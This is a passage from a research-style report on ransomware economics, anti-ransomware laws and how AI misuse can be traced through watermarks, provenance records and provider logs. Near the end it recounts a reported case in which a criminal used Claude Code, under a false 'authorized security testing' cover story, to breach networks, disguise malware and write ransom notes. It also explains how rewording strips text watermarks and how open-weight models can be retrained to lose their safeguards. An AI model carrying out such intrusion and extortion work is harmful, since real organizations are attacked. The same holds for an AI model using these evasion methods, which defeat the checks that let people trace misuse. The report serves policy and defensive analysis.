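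Coveware points out that many MOVEit victims could work out what Cl0p had taken, and that the data stolen in the Cleo attack were not very sensitive. Neither explanation fits the Oracle campaign. Its victims often held sensitive commercial data and could not tell how much of it had been stolen. In 2021 that would have made them likely to pay, but few even replied to the gang.

By then, victims and their lawyers better understood what a payment could buy. Paying does not remove a company's legal duty to notify the people whose data were stolen, and it does little to prevent lawsuits. No one can check that the criminals have deleted their copies, either. Distrust of the criminals and legal advice therefore seem to explain most of the fall in payments for mass data theft. Their effects are hard to separate, because a lawyer who advises against paying will usually cite both the legal reasons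 and the risk that the criminals will keep the data.

Police contributed to the distrust when they found paid victims' data on LockBit's servers. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that a law firm cited that discovery while negotiating with another gang in 2026. The firm had still authorized $1 million, but it wanted proof that the gang would destroy every copy of the data. There is less evidence that police affected payment rates in other ways. *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (CTIIC, 2025), a US intelligence assessment, credits police with slowing the annual growth in attacks from 77% to 15%, but those figures don't measure victims' willingness to pay.

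A shift to smaller victims is a weak explanation for the fall in the payment rate. Corsin Camichel, who runs the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that gangs were turning to small and medium-sized companies because they assumed these pay faster. If they were right, the shift should have raised the payment rate. The median payment also more than quadrupled in 2025, to almost $60,000, which would be surprising if the victims who paid were getting smaller.

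Payment bans have hardly been tested. The British ban, reported this December in *UK to enact ransomware payments ban for public sector and critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026), comes too late to explain any of the decline.

Backups probably matter most when attackers encrypt data, since a victim who cannot work has a stronger reason to pay than one who faces only embarrassment. But the public evidence that backups caused the fall in payments is largely the opinion of companies that sell security services.

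### Theft by telephone

Attackers have adapted by choosing victims who place a high value on secrecy. The Silent Ransom Group, also known as Luna Moth, steals data without encrypting it and mainly targets American law firms, which hold their clients' secrets. Researchers at Google's security company Mandiant found that the group had targeted dozens of legal, financial and other professional firms between January and May 2026 (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, *Seeking Counsel*, 2026).

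The group first phones or emails an employee, posing as IT support. The caller then persuades the employee to open a remote-access program that real support staff also use. *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (Palmer, 2026) describes scripts for answering likely objections, and how one criminal keeps the victim talking while another operates the computer. The FBI warned in May that if this fails, the group may send someone to the office (*Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering*, 2026).

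In early October 2026 an unidentified person published thousands of the group's internal messages. The group tracked negotiations like a sales pipeline, moving victims from "chat" through "offer" and "contract" to "gold". One victim first offered $100,000 and ended with a $6 million contract. The settlements marked "gold" add up to roughly $200 million. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the total to 27 law firms over six months, an average of $7.7 million each. That total would be a quarter of all the ransoms Chainalysis counted worldwide in 2025.

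These are the criminals' own figures, and the archive also contains boasts and fantasies. Chainalysis linked some of the payment addresses to known extortions by the group but could not confirm the total. *Advokatbyråer tvingas betala hundratals miljoner till hackare* (Law firms forced to pay hundreds of millions to hackers, in Swedish; Stenlund, 2026) gave a lower figure in August, reporting that large international law firms had paid hackers about $50 million so far that year. That count stops earlier and probably misses payments that firms kept secret.

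Individual cases make large ransom payments believable. Legal Cheek's *Weil reportedly pays up to $20 million after hackers steal client data* (2026) summarizes press accounts that the New York law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid between $18 million and $20 million within three days of the demand. The firm has not confirmed this. Another law firm, Jones Day, faced a $13 million demand, but Cyber Daily found no evidence that it paid.

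Backups would not have helped Weil, since the attackers left its systems running and teiss reported no encryption. Multi-factor login and monitoring software also help less here, because the employee has already logged in and the remote-access program is legitimate. Check Point, which analysed the leak, recommends that staff verify unexpected IT requests through a separate channel they already know, and that companies restrict which remote-access tools employees can install.

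Victims learning not to pay for stolen data does not easily explain why the group apparently succeeded where Cl0p failed. One difference is the type of data. Hinton notes that the files from Cl0p's Windchill campaign were mostly engineering documents, which bring less regulatory pressure than personal data. Another is probably secrecy. A mass theft soon becomes news, so a payment cannot hide it, but a law firm that the group approaches privately may hope that paying will keep its clients from finding out.

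The leak has made that hope less reasonable, because it identified several victims that had paid to keep their names out of the news. Paying can also attract further extortion. A group calling itself Ransom Busters offers to delete past victims' stolen data for $20,000 to $60,000, and ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Scam Group Claims It Can Help Delete Stolen Data* (2026) reports that the criminals who stole the data, or their associates, are probably behind the offer.

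Sending people into offices also creates problems for the attackers. The Silent Ransom Group's apparent leader estimated that only one recruit in ten was usable, and the name of one chat channel suggests that an agent was caught in Chicago. A gang based in Russia that relies on agents in American cities loses some of the protection of its safe haven.

Coveware expects some gangs to return to encryption, which produces more predictable payments than stolen data. The Sophos survey found that encryption was already increasing in 2026. Companies that neglect their backups because they have come to see data theft as the main threat would then be easier to extort.

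## Which laws have made a difference?

The best argument that laws can work against ransomware is that some of them bind people the authorities can find. A criminal in Russia can ignore American extortion law, but the exchange that turns his bitcoin into cash can usually lose its licence, and the hospital that pays him has a board and a bank account that the authorities can reach. Governments have tried identity checks at exchanges, sanctions, bans on ransom payments and reporting requirements.

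### Identity checks at exchanges

The trail of a ransom payment often ends at a cryptocurrency exchange, and investigators then depend on the exchange's customer records. Exchanges keep those records largely because the law requires it. The US Treasury has treated them as money transmitters since 2013, so they must run anti-money-laundering checks and report suspicious transactions. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, extended similar duties to exchanges worldwide, although each country has to write them into its own law. Enforcement is uneven, and *Countering Ransomware* (Radu, 2025), which compares four governments, describes exchanges as typically underregulated.

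The best evidence that identity checks matter comes from where attackers cashed out. In 2017 Google researchers reported that 95% of the ransoms they had traced went through BTC-e, a Russian-run exchange that asked new customers for little more than an email address. American authorities shut it down that July. Criminals then turned to other lax exchanges, including Suex, Garantex and Bitzlato. Bitzlato advertised that it required neither selfies nor passports. Convenience may explain part of this, since a criminal in Russia wants roubles, but attackers would have had less reason to favour these exchanges if identity checks elsewhere had not hindered them.

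Some LockBit affiliates offered victims a 20% discount for paying in Monero, which suggests how much avoiding a trace can be worth to them. In the earlier invented example, that discount would halve the attacker's expected profit if every victim accepted it.

The duties to check customers and report suspicious transactions work best on companies that want to stay in business. Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2023 and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. The Treasury said it had failed to report over 100,000 suspicious transactions, some of them connected to ransomware. No ransomware gang has faced a penalty that large. But criminals can get around the checks by renting or buying accounts from people who have passed them, or by finding just one careless exchange.

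No one knows how much these duties have reduced ransomware. Radu cites Chainalysis, which attributed the fall in ransom payments in 2024 partly to action against money laundering and partly to better defences but did not separate their effects.

### Sanctions on gangs and their suppliers

When the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctions someone, Americans and American companies may not send that person money. OFAC explained in 2020 and again in 2021 that this includes ransoms. A victim can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know who was behind the attack. The maximum is twice the payment or a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. Insurers, negotiators and banks that help with the payment run the same risk. OFAC will normally refuse permission to pay, but it treats a prompt report to the police as a strong reason for leniency. British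 officials take a similar view of early reporting, according to the law firm RPC's *Ransoms and Sanctions and Fines (oh my!)*.

Sanctions give victims a reason not to pay, and give their advisers a reason to recommend against paying. But they depend heavily on knowing who the attacker is. The United States sanctioned a Russian gang called Evil Corp in December 2019, and the gang responded by repeatedly renaming its ransomware. Mandiant concluded that by 2022 some of its members were attacking with LockBit. So many affiliates leased LockBit that a victim could not easily tell whether its attacker was under sanctions.

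Governments have also sanctioned ransomware gangs' suppliers. In 2021 the United States sanctioned a cryptocurrency exchange, Suex, for the first time. It sanctioned another, Garantex, in April 2022, but Garantex continued to handle large sums until police seized its servers in March 2025, and a successor called Grinex soon appeared. In February 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting firm that had rented servers to LockBit affiliates. Sanctions cut a supplier off from Western banks and partners, but this may matter little to a company whose customers and bankers are mostly Russian.

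The United Kingdom has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The government aims to expose the criminals, make it harder for them to profit and weaken other criminals' trust in the services they use, according to MacColl, Mott and Saiz Erausquin's *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce*, a RUSI report on a workshop with 35 specialists.

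Some evidence supports the loss of trust. Saiz Erausquin told Computer Weekly that public exposure had some success in making LockBit toxic, but that the practical impact of cyber sanctions varies widely. A separate taskforce that RUSI convened on state-backed hacking concluded that sanctions work best alongside diplomacy, policing and intelligence. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the taskforce also found that sanctioning a gang can drive affiliates away and prompt it to rebrand, but that gaps in the evidence make the overall effect hard to judge.

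LockBit's income collapsed in 2024 after both the police seizure and the sanctions on Khoroshev, so nobody can say how much of the fall each caused.

Britain has also done little to enforce its cyber sanctions. The authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach only this year, according to Martin (2026) in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. Companies may still comply for fear of being the first to be punished, especially if their insurers and lawyers insist.

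### Banning payment altogether

Sanctions forbid payments to particular people. A payment ban forbids certain victims from paying anyone.

The case for a ban on ransom payments rests on a collective-action problem, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off. *Domestic and international approaches to combating ransomware* (van Benthem and Radu, 2026) lists this problem among five reasons why ransomware is hard to fight. Suppose an attack costs a hospital £5 million if it refuses to pay and £2 million, including the ransom, if it pays. Paying saves the hospital £3 million, but the ransom also finances further attacks and teaches criminals that hospitals pay. If this costs other organizations £4 million, they would all be better off if nobody paid, yet each hospital would still do best by paying. A ban could stop hospitals from paying, and once attackers believed it would,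 few hospitals would have to bear the extra £3 million.

North Carolina banned ransom payments by state agencies and local governments in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. North Carolina's law also prohibits communicating with the attacker. It applies to attackers who encrypt data and then offer to decrypt it for a ransom, so it does not seem to cover those who only steal data and threaten to publish it. Florida's definition includes ransom demands made in exchange for not publishing data.

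The British government announced on 3 December 2026 that it would ban ransomware payments by the whole public sector, including schools, councils and hospitals, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The Cabinet Office calls this the first ban of its kind. It would be the first national ban to cover private companies, but bans on public bodies already exist. The ban is not yet law. The government intends to include it in the National Security Bill announced in the King's Speech, and to publish more detail in a National Cyber Action Plan later in December.

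One objection to payment bans is that victims will pay in secret. An organization that breaks the ban has a reason to avoid the police, and the attacker can demand more money by threatening to expose the payment. This danger seems greater for private companies than for councils, because auditors examine councils' spending. The behaviour of law firms that paid the Silent Ransom Group suggests that some companies would still pay in secret.

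A ban could also ruin victims that cannot recover by themselves, such as a small manufacturer without backups. The British plan avoids this by letting ordinary small firms pay, and adds £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses with security. But most of the organizations it bars from paying are not businesses of that kind, and the law firm Slaughter and May asks in *Will you have to report paying a ransom* how the government will fund the new rules. A hospital that does not pay may have to cancel operations. Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* warns of extended disruption if critical services cannot pay, and calls the assumption that attackers will lose interest in them "untested".

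Critics of the plan disagree about how attackers would react. *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, predicts that they will move to private firms, suppliers and smaller businesses. Others doubt that attackers choose their victims carefully enough for a ban to influence them. Martin reports that the government will not publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered by the ban, and that a spokesperson did not respond when asked how it could deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is covered.

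The invented attacker expects a profit of $4,000 per attempt. To work out both reactions, suppose a ban covers a tenth of his potential victims and all of them obey.

- If he cannot tell which victims are barred, the share who pay drops from 25% to 22.5%, and his profit drops to $3,000. He keeps attacking hospitals. To eliminate his profit, the ban would have to cover 40% of his victims.
- If he can tell, he avoids the barred victims and earns as much as before from the rest, provided that he can find enough of them. The hospitals are safer and everyone else is in more danger.

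Real attackers are probably only partly selective about their victims. Many break in wherever they find a weakness, but they usually look up a victim's size before setting a ransom, and they can recognise a school or a council without an official list. They could then drop a victim that is barred from paying before spending days on the attack. A ban on payments changes less where public bodies already refuse to pay, as many British government departments must.

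There is little before-and-after evidence on the American bans. Florida's ban has not stopped every attack on state agencies. In 2024 the gang RansomHub attacked the state's Department of Health and published stolen data when the state did not pay. Even a useful effect would be hard to detect in one state. If a state's public bodies suffered ten attacks a year and a ban prevented a fifth of them, the count would fall from about 50 in the five years before the ban to 40 in the five years after. If the ban had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. Leak sites are a particularly bad source for this comparison, because a ban that everyone obeyed could increase the number of public bodies listed even as attacks on them fell.

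It is unclear whether an older ban on paying extortionists reduced the crime. In 1991 Italy began freezing the assets of kidnapping victims' families so that they could not pay ransoms. Kidnappings fell afterwards, but they had been falling since the late 1970s, and critics argued that some families stopped telling the police.

The case for banning ransom payments is good in theory but almost untested. It is strongest for organizations that can restore their own systems, because they lose the least by refusing to pay.

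### Making victims report

Before Australia made reporting compulsory, its officials estimated that only one in five ransomware victims came forward, according to TechSpot's *Australia becomes first country to force disclosure of ransomware payments*. Newer laws and proposals try to increase reporting in different ways.

| Country | Who must report | What they report, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
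| Australia | Businesses with annual turnover of at least A$3 million, and critical infrastructure operators | Payments, within 72 hours of paying | In force since 30 May 2025 |
| United States | Critical infrastructure organizations that the rule covers | Serious incidents within 72 hours, and payments within 24 hours | Awaiting White House approval in November 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Medium and large organizations | Attacks within 72 hours of discovery, with a further report after 28 days | Planned for the National Security Bill |

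Australia's turnover threshold for reporting ransom payments covers only about 6.5% of registered businesses but roughly half of the economy, The Record reported. In the first eight months, 75 of these businesses and 19 critical infrastructure operators reported paying ransoms, according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups*. The maximum fine for failing to report is A$19,800, which is unlikely to deter a large company, and the government began to emphasize enforcement only in January 2026.

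The 94 reports have already shown that the older figures were incomplete. They amount to about 141 payments a year, while figures that Radu quotes from the security company Cyberint show only 101 ransomware incidents of any kind in Australia in 2024. Ransomware may have grown since then, but Cyberint probably also missed many victims who paid quietly.

Officials still cannot tell from reports under Australia's law what share of victims pay, because victims who refuse do not have to report. The British and American rules would cover attacks as well as payments, so officials could calculate the share, at least for larger organizations. The Australian government also keeps the amounts confidential, so outsiders learn even less. The Strategist's *Mandatory ransomware reporting* argues that the government should share what it learns so that companies can manage their risks better.

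The American rule has taken much longer. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after the Colonial Pipeline attack and the large SolarWinds espionage campaign. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025. It then planned to finish by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule reached the White House on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

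Companies had asked CISA, with some justification, for a narrower rule that would fit better with their other obligations. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a government count of 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form. Healey argues that officials should first decide how they will use a report, since this determines what it must contain and how quickly they need it.

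None of the three deadlines in the table is well suited to recovering a ransom, because attackers usually move the coins within hours. A later report can still help investigators connect attacks and find the exchange where the coins end up.

Britain's earlier plan would have required victims outside the sectors banned from paying ransoms to tell officials before they paid. The government could then have blocked illegal payments, and police would have had a chance to track the money from the first transfer. Martin reports that the December announcement did not mention this requirement, and that victims would now disclose payments only afterwards. Dropping it spares companies a delay during an emergency, but also removes the part of the plan most likely to help police recover money.

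Reports can also help protect other organizations. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, sent more than 4,400 warnings of possible attacks in the year to June 2026, up almost 80% (Martin, 2026, *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*). But more than half of the warnings to individual organizations drew on formerly secret intelligence, so the increase is weak evidence that compulsory payment reports help in this way.

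### Four countries compared

Most governments combine several of these measures. Radu sorts what governments do into five levers. *Technical* measures include backups and monitoring, and *institutional* measures decide which agency is responsible. *Legal* measures cover criminal law and police powers, *regulatory* measures cover security standards and reporting duties, and *political* measures include funding and diplomacy. Radu applied the framework to four countries between 2021 and 2024.

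| Country | Main emphasis | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Disrupting gangs abroad, with new police powers and duties on companies | 107 in 2023, 101 in 2024 |
| Costa Rica | Technical improvements and education after Conti crippled its government in 2022 | No comparable figures |
| France | General security standards and domestic technology | 130 in 2024, 21% fewer than in 2023 |
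| Singapore | Wider duties on critical systems, and plans to trace payments better | 132 in both 2022 and 2023 |

Radu plausibly concludes that no single measure is enough, but the figures cannot establish this. Radu describes a decline in three of the countries, but Singapore's count did not change, and chance could easily explain the fall in Australia's. Australia's reporting duty also began after the period covered by the data. The clearest fall was in France, which Radu says put general resilience ahead of action aimed specifically at ransomware. The LockBit takedown or better backups might explain that fall just as well as any French policy.

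An unusual French law of 2023 lets insurers cover ransoms only if the victim reports the attack within 72 hours. A company that might ignore a small fine has a strong reason to report if it would otherwise lose the insurance money. Critics of ransom insurance say that reimbursement encourages victims to pay, while supporters reply that insurers demand better security from their customers.

### Why police technique needs law

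Laws also authorize police to take technical action against gangs. An agent who entered Hive's servers without a warrant would have been breaking into computers much as the gang did. The FBI needed a judge's permission to seize the bitcoin Colonial Pipeline had paid as ransom, even though it already had the private key.

Police sometimes need new legal authority to use a technique. Until December 2016, American magistrate judges could generally approve searches only in their own districts, which was a problem when a suspect had used Tor to hide his computer's location. An amendment to the federal rules of criminal procedure now lets them approve a remote search in such cases. In 2021, Australia created data disruption warrants, which allow police to alter or delete data on a suspect's computer to frustrate a crime.

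Law and investigative technique are each more useful when the other is present. Suppose that tracing leads to an exchange in 60% of cases, and that half of those exchanges have checked the customer's identity and will answer a warrant. Investigators then get a name in 30% of cases. Perfect tracing would raise this only to 50%, and perfect compliance by exchanges only to 60%. If either were missing, they would get no names this way. In the real case of the exchange Garantex, sanctions alone did not close it, and police could not have seized its servers without court orders.

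Law also limits what police may do abroad. Van Benthem and Radu warn that enforcement on another country's territory can conflict with its sovereignty, so breaking into a server in an uncooperative country is legally risky even when it is technically easy. But the uncooperative country may have obligations too. They quote Austria's official position that a state violates international law if it learns that criminals on its territory are attacking another state with ransomware and refuses to investigate. The victim state only has to trace the attack to that territory and notify its government, not prove who the attackers are. Not every government accepts that this duty exists, and an international court could generally rule on it only if both states had agreed to its jurisdiction.

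## Can misuse of AI be traced to a person?

A ransomware investigator usually has a payment address and traces on the victim's machines, but someone investigating a fraudulent letter or a faked recording may have little besides the content itself. People often confuse three questions about that content: whether AI made it, which AI system made it, and who used the system. To punish anyone, a prosecutor needs to know who used the system, but the marks required by new laws show only whether AI made the content and which system made it.

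| Technique | Did AI make it? | Which system? | Who used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that looks for typical AI style | Gives a probability | Rarely | No |
| Watermark, a hidden pattern in the content | Yes, if the pattern survives | Yes, if the checker has the right key | No, in the case of Claude and OpenAI's tools |
| Signed provenance record attached to a file | Yes, if still attached | Yes | Usually not |
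| The AI provider's account records | Yes, if the provider kept the output | Yes | An account, and sometimes a person |

### Watermarks in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each partly at random from several likely ones. Watermarking software uses a secret key to steer these choices, leaving a pattern that readers cannot see but anyone with the key can test for.

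*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple design. Before each token, the software uses the key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and it makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. A person writing without the key uses green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The detector counts them and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

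where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. If the detector reports a watermark whenever z is above 4, it should wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

In an invented example, half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token email contains 140 green tokens. Chance would produce about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so the z-score is 5.7 and the detector finds the watermark. The table shows the results if the investigator has only part of the email, or if someone has reworded half of it without the key.

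| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | z | Watermark found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole email | 200 | 140 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Short extract | 50 | 35 | 2.8 | No |
| Whole email, half reworded | 200 | 120 | 2.8 | No |

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that this test flags more unmarked texts as watermarked than the formula implies.

The AI company Anthropic uses a version of a different method, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, for its Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the key and the last few words, instead of the usual random numbers, settle the choice between, say, "overcast" and "grey". Neither word becomes more common overall. Where only one word is correct, as in the title of a famous book or in much computer code, the software leaves no mark. The watermark contains no information about the user, the user's organization or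 the conversation.

### How well do text watermarks work?

Recent tests differ on how often a detector finds SynthID, even in unaltered text. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), which examined whether courts could rely on watermarks, reported a detection rate of only 20%. *AliMark* (2026) reported near-perfect detection in unaltered passages of 12 sentences. Both found steep losses after software had reworded the text. In the forensic study, rewording removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. The same study cites a 2025 test in which detection stayed higher, at about 50% after rewording and 23% after translation.

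Differences in text length, amount of rewording and detector strictness probably explain much of this disagreement. Few unaltered texts passed the forensic study's test, so those that did may have passed narrowly. If so, almost any change would have pushed them below the threshold. The watermark in a long text might survive changes better. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

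False positives matter more than missed watermarks if someone might go to prison. In the forensic study, SynthID's detector had a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and one of the texts it wrongly flagged was a standard typing-test sentence. Suppose an investigator checks 1,000 suspicious emails, of which 100 carry the watermark. At the study's rates, the detector would correctly flag 20 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 49 of the other 900, so most of the flagged emails would have no watermark. A flag could help an investigator decide which company to ask for records, but it would be poor evidence in court.

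Better watermarks may be possible. *PASA* (2026) proposes one tied to the meaning of a passage instead of its exact words. In its developers' own tests, it survived rewording better than older methods, but those tests used much smaller models than the ones most people use today. Detecting any watermark also requires a long enough stretch of text that is close to what the model wrote, as *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes.

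### Images, audio and signed records

Image watermarks are tiny changes to the pixels, and audio watermarks are changes that listeners cannot hear. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July. The image watermarks can survive a screenshot, but OpenAI warns that compression, cropping and other edits can weaken watermarks and that an audio clip may be too short to check. The announcement gives no error rates.

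The main standard for signed provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The software that makes an image writes a short record of how it did so, calculates a digital fingerprint of the image, and signs both with the software company's private key. Anyone can then check the signature against the company's public certificate. The check fails if somebody has changed the image or the record.

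A signed record is hard to forge as long as the company protects its key, but it is easy to lose. Screenshots don't include it, and many uploads and file format changes remove it. The signature also belongs to the company that made the software, so a C2PA record from Claude shows that Claude produced or processed a file, but not who asked it to.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) asks companies to use both a watermark and a record for most images, audio and video, because each method has a different weakness. A watermark may survive when the record is gone, but the record can hold more detail, such as the name of the system and the time.

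IPTC, a standards body for news media, points out that an investigator with an image of unknown origin currently has to try each company's detector in turn. Companies that signed the code must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Some already share technology. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Nvidia and OpenAI among Google's partners on SynthID.

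Other detectors need no watermark or key. Pangram, for example, looks for phrasing that is common in AI writing. Such tools are useful when a mark is missing, but they can flag human writing that contains the same phrasing or miss text from a new model that avoids it. The experts who drafted the European code concluded that detectors for unmarked content were not yet mature enough to meet the legal standard. Their code lets companies restrict access to the results to verified experts, such as police, regulators and journalists.

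Content without a mark may still be AI-generated, because some systems add no marks and editing can remove them. A mark also doesn't prove that AI came up with the content. Anthropic warns in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that Claude may only have translated or proofread text that someone else wrote.

### What the provider knows

When someone uses an AI model over the internet, the model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can record the prompts and answers, the customer's email address and payment details, and the network addresses the customer connected from. Investigators could use these records to help identify someone who misused the model, much as police use a cryptocurrency exchange's customer records when they trace a ransom.

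Suppose police find a fraudulent letter and a watermark test suggests that Claude wrote it. They could ask Anthropic to search any stored answers for the same wording. A match would lead to an account, and the account would lead to a bank card or a home internet connection. The bank or internet company could then provide a name. Any of these steps can fail, because Anthropic may have deleted the answer, the card may be stolen, or the customer may have hidden the connection behind a service like First VPN.

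European rules do not guarantee that the first step will work. The European Commission's code makes it optional for companies to store outputs so they can recognise them later, and it contains no general commitment to keep prompts. A company that does store outputs must give users control over what it keeps and for how long. That control protects innocent users, but it may also let a careful criminal have the evidence deleted.

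A provider could instead give each customer a separate watermark key, so that a marked text could be traced to an account. The detector would then have to try every key. With a million customers and the threshold of 4 from the earlier example, an unmarked text would match about 30 keys by chance. Raising the threshold to about 6.5 would restore roughly the original overall error rate, but a text with 70% green tokens would then have to be about 265 tokens long to be detected, up from 100. Separate keys would also let the company, or anyone who obtained the keys, identify a whistleblower who had used AI to polish an anonymous letter.

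### An extortion campaign run with Claude

A provider can also start tracing misuse from the account, without a watermark. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write software and run commands, to steal data and extort its owners. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

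Claude did much of the work that several criminals would share in an ordinary ransomware attack. It scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped the criminal break into networks and collect passwords, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then sorted the stolen files, studied victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a tailored ransom note. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually with a deadline of two or three days, and threatened to publish the stolen files instead of encrypting victims' data.

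All this passed through Anthropic's service, so the company could reconstruct the campaign in unusual detail. It had the criminal's standing instructions to Claude, which included a cover story about authorized security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier, a program that recognizes this kind of activity, and a second detection method. It also gave technical indicators to partners so they could look for the same criminal.

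But Anthropic did not publicly identify the person. It also did not say what first drew its attention to the accounts or how many victims paid, and it mentioned partners but not police when describing its response. The criminal instructed Claude to communicate in Russian, which is weak evidence of where they lived, since people in many countries speak it.

Even the number of people involved is uncertain. Anthropic refers to a single cybercriminal, while *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic's AI in Global Extortion Campaign* (Constantinescu, 2025), an article for the security company Bitdefender, calls the culprits a gang. According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person with AI agents can now do what might once have taken a team. If so, investigators may lose one of their best sources, which is people inside the gang. Conti's chats and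 BlackCat's control panel became available because those gangs had members and recruits who could leak or inform. A criminal who works only with software has no partners to betray him, although the AI provider may have a record of everything he typed.

The misuse was publicly traced only as far as an account. That was enough for a ban, just as a Bitcoin address is enough for an exchange to block a payment, but a banned user can open another account or switch to another company's model. Police could also have followed any Bitcoin payments.

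In one case in the same report, Anthropic went further and attributed accounts to North Korea. The accounts belonged to workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. Anthropic discovered the accounts through recent public reporting and found more by exchanging intelligence privately. Anthropic's records were most useful here when combined with what outsiders already knew.

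### Checking users and identifying agents

AI companies could make account records more useful by verifying customers' identities, as cryptocurrency exchanges must. An investigator who reached an account would then be more likely to find a real name. But such checks have limits. At exchanges, criminals rent or buy verified accounts and move to whichever company has the weakest checks.

Identity checks would threaten privacy more at an AI provider than at a cryptocurrency exchange. People ask AI models about illnesses, divorces, debts and politics, and a provider that checked everyone's passport would hold a file of such questions under each person's name, which hackers could steal or governments could demand. Some people would also lose access because they have no accepted identity document. A narrower rule would require verification only for the few functions that are most useful to attackers.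 De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, suggests exploring such checks for sensitive components of otherwise open models, but considers them technically challenging.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, add another link between a crime and the person behind it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses agents that hire people through online job platforms. In February 2026, one agent advertised on the site RentAHuman for somebody to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. If the errand had been to collect a fraud victim's cash, police might have caught the courier, who might not have known about the crime. Police would still have had to trace the advertisement to the agent, and the agent to its user.

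Identifying the user of an AI agent may not settle who is responsible. Krook describes a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by committing a crime. In another scenario the user is anonymous, so nobody can establish what they intended. Krook would hold users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent, but they would still have to find the user.

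Identifiers for agents could help trace misuse to a person. The provider would issue each agent a signed number, which the agent would present to any website where it opened an account or placed an order. The website would see only the number, but the provider would know which customer it belonged to and could tell police if they had a warrant. A permanent number would let websites track a person's agent from site to site, so a more private design would use a different number for each site. But criminals could run agents without identifiers. To stop them, websites would have to turn away every unidentified agent, including those of people who run their own software for good reasons.

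### When there is no provider

None of these account records exist if the criminal downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and runs it privately. De Gregorio explains that the developer then cannot control or monitor how people use the model. The user can switch off any watermark and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Some criminals don't need to do this work themselves, because by early 2025 sellers on dark-web forums were offering Xanthorox AI, a model built for cyberattacks and meant to run on private machines.

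An early draft of the European code suggested that developers build marks into the parameters of open models during training, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *EU AI Act* (2025). The final version only encourages developers to add watermarks at the model level. For models under free and open-source licences, the documentation need only advise users not to remove the signed records. De Gregorio would put the duty to watermark on applications built with open models, since people who have the model itself can often remove the mark.

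Investigators still have other evidence. Large models need expensive hardware, which the criminal may have rented from a hosting company that keeps customer records. Smaller models run on an ordinary computer and leave no such record. The criminal also has to reach victims through email accounts, phone numbers, social media profiles or advertisements, all of which companies supply. Any money has to arrive in a bank account or at a cryptocurrency address. Police used such evidence against fraud long before generative AI. It is scarcer in manipulation campaigns, which may not involve taking money from the audience.

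### Laws that require marks

Several governments now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. The European Union's rule is in Article 50 of its AI Act, and California's is in its AI Transparency Act. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025.

| Law | What companies must mark | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
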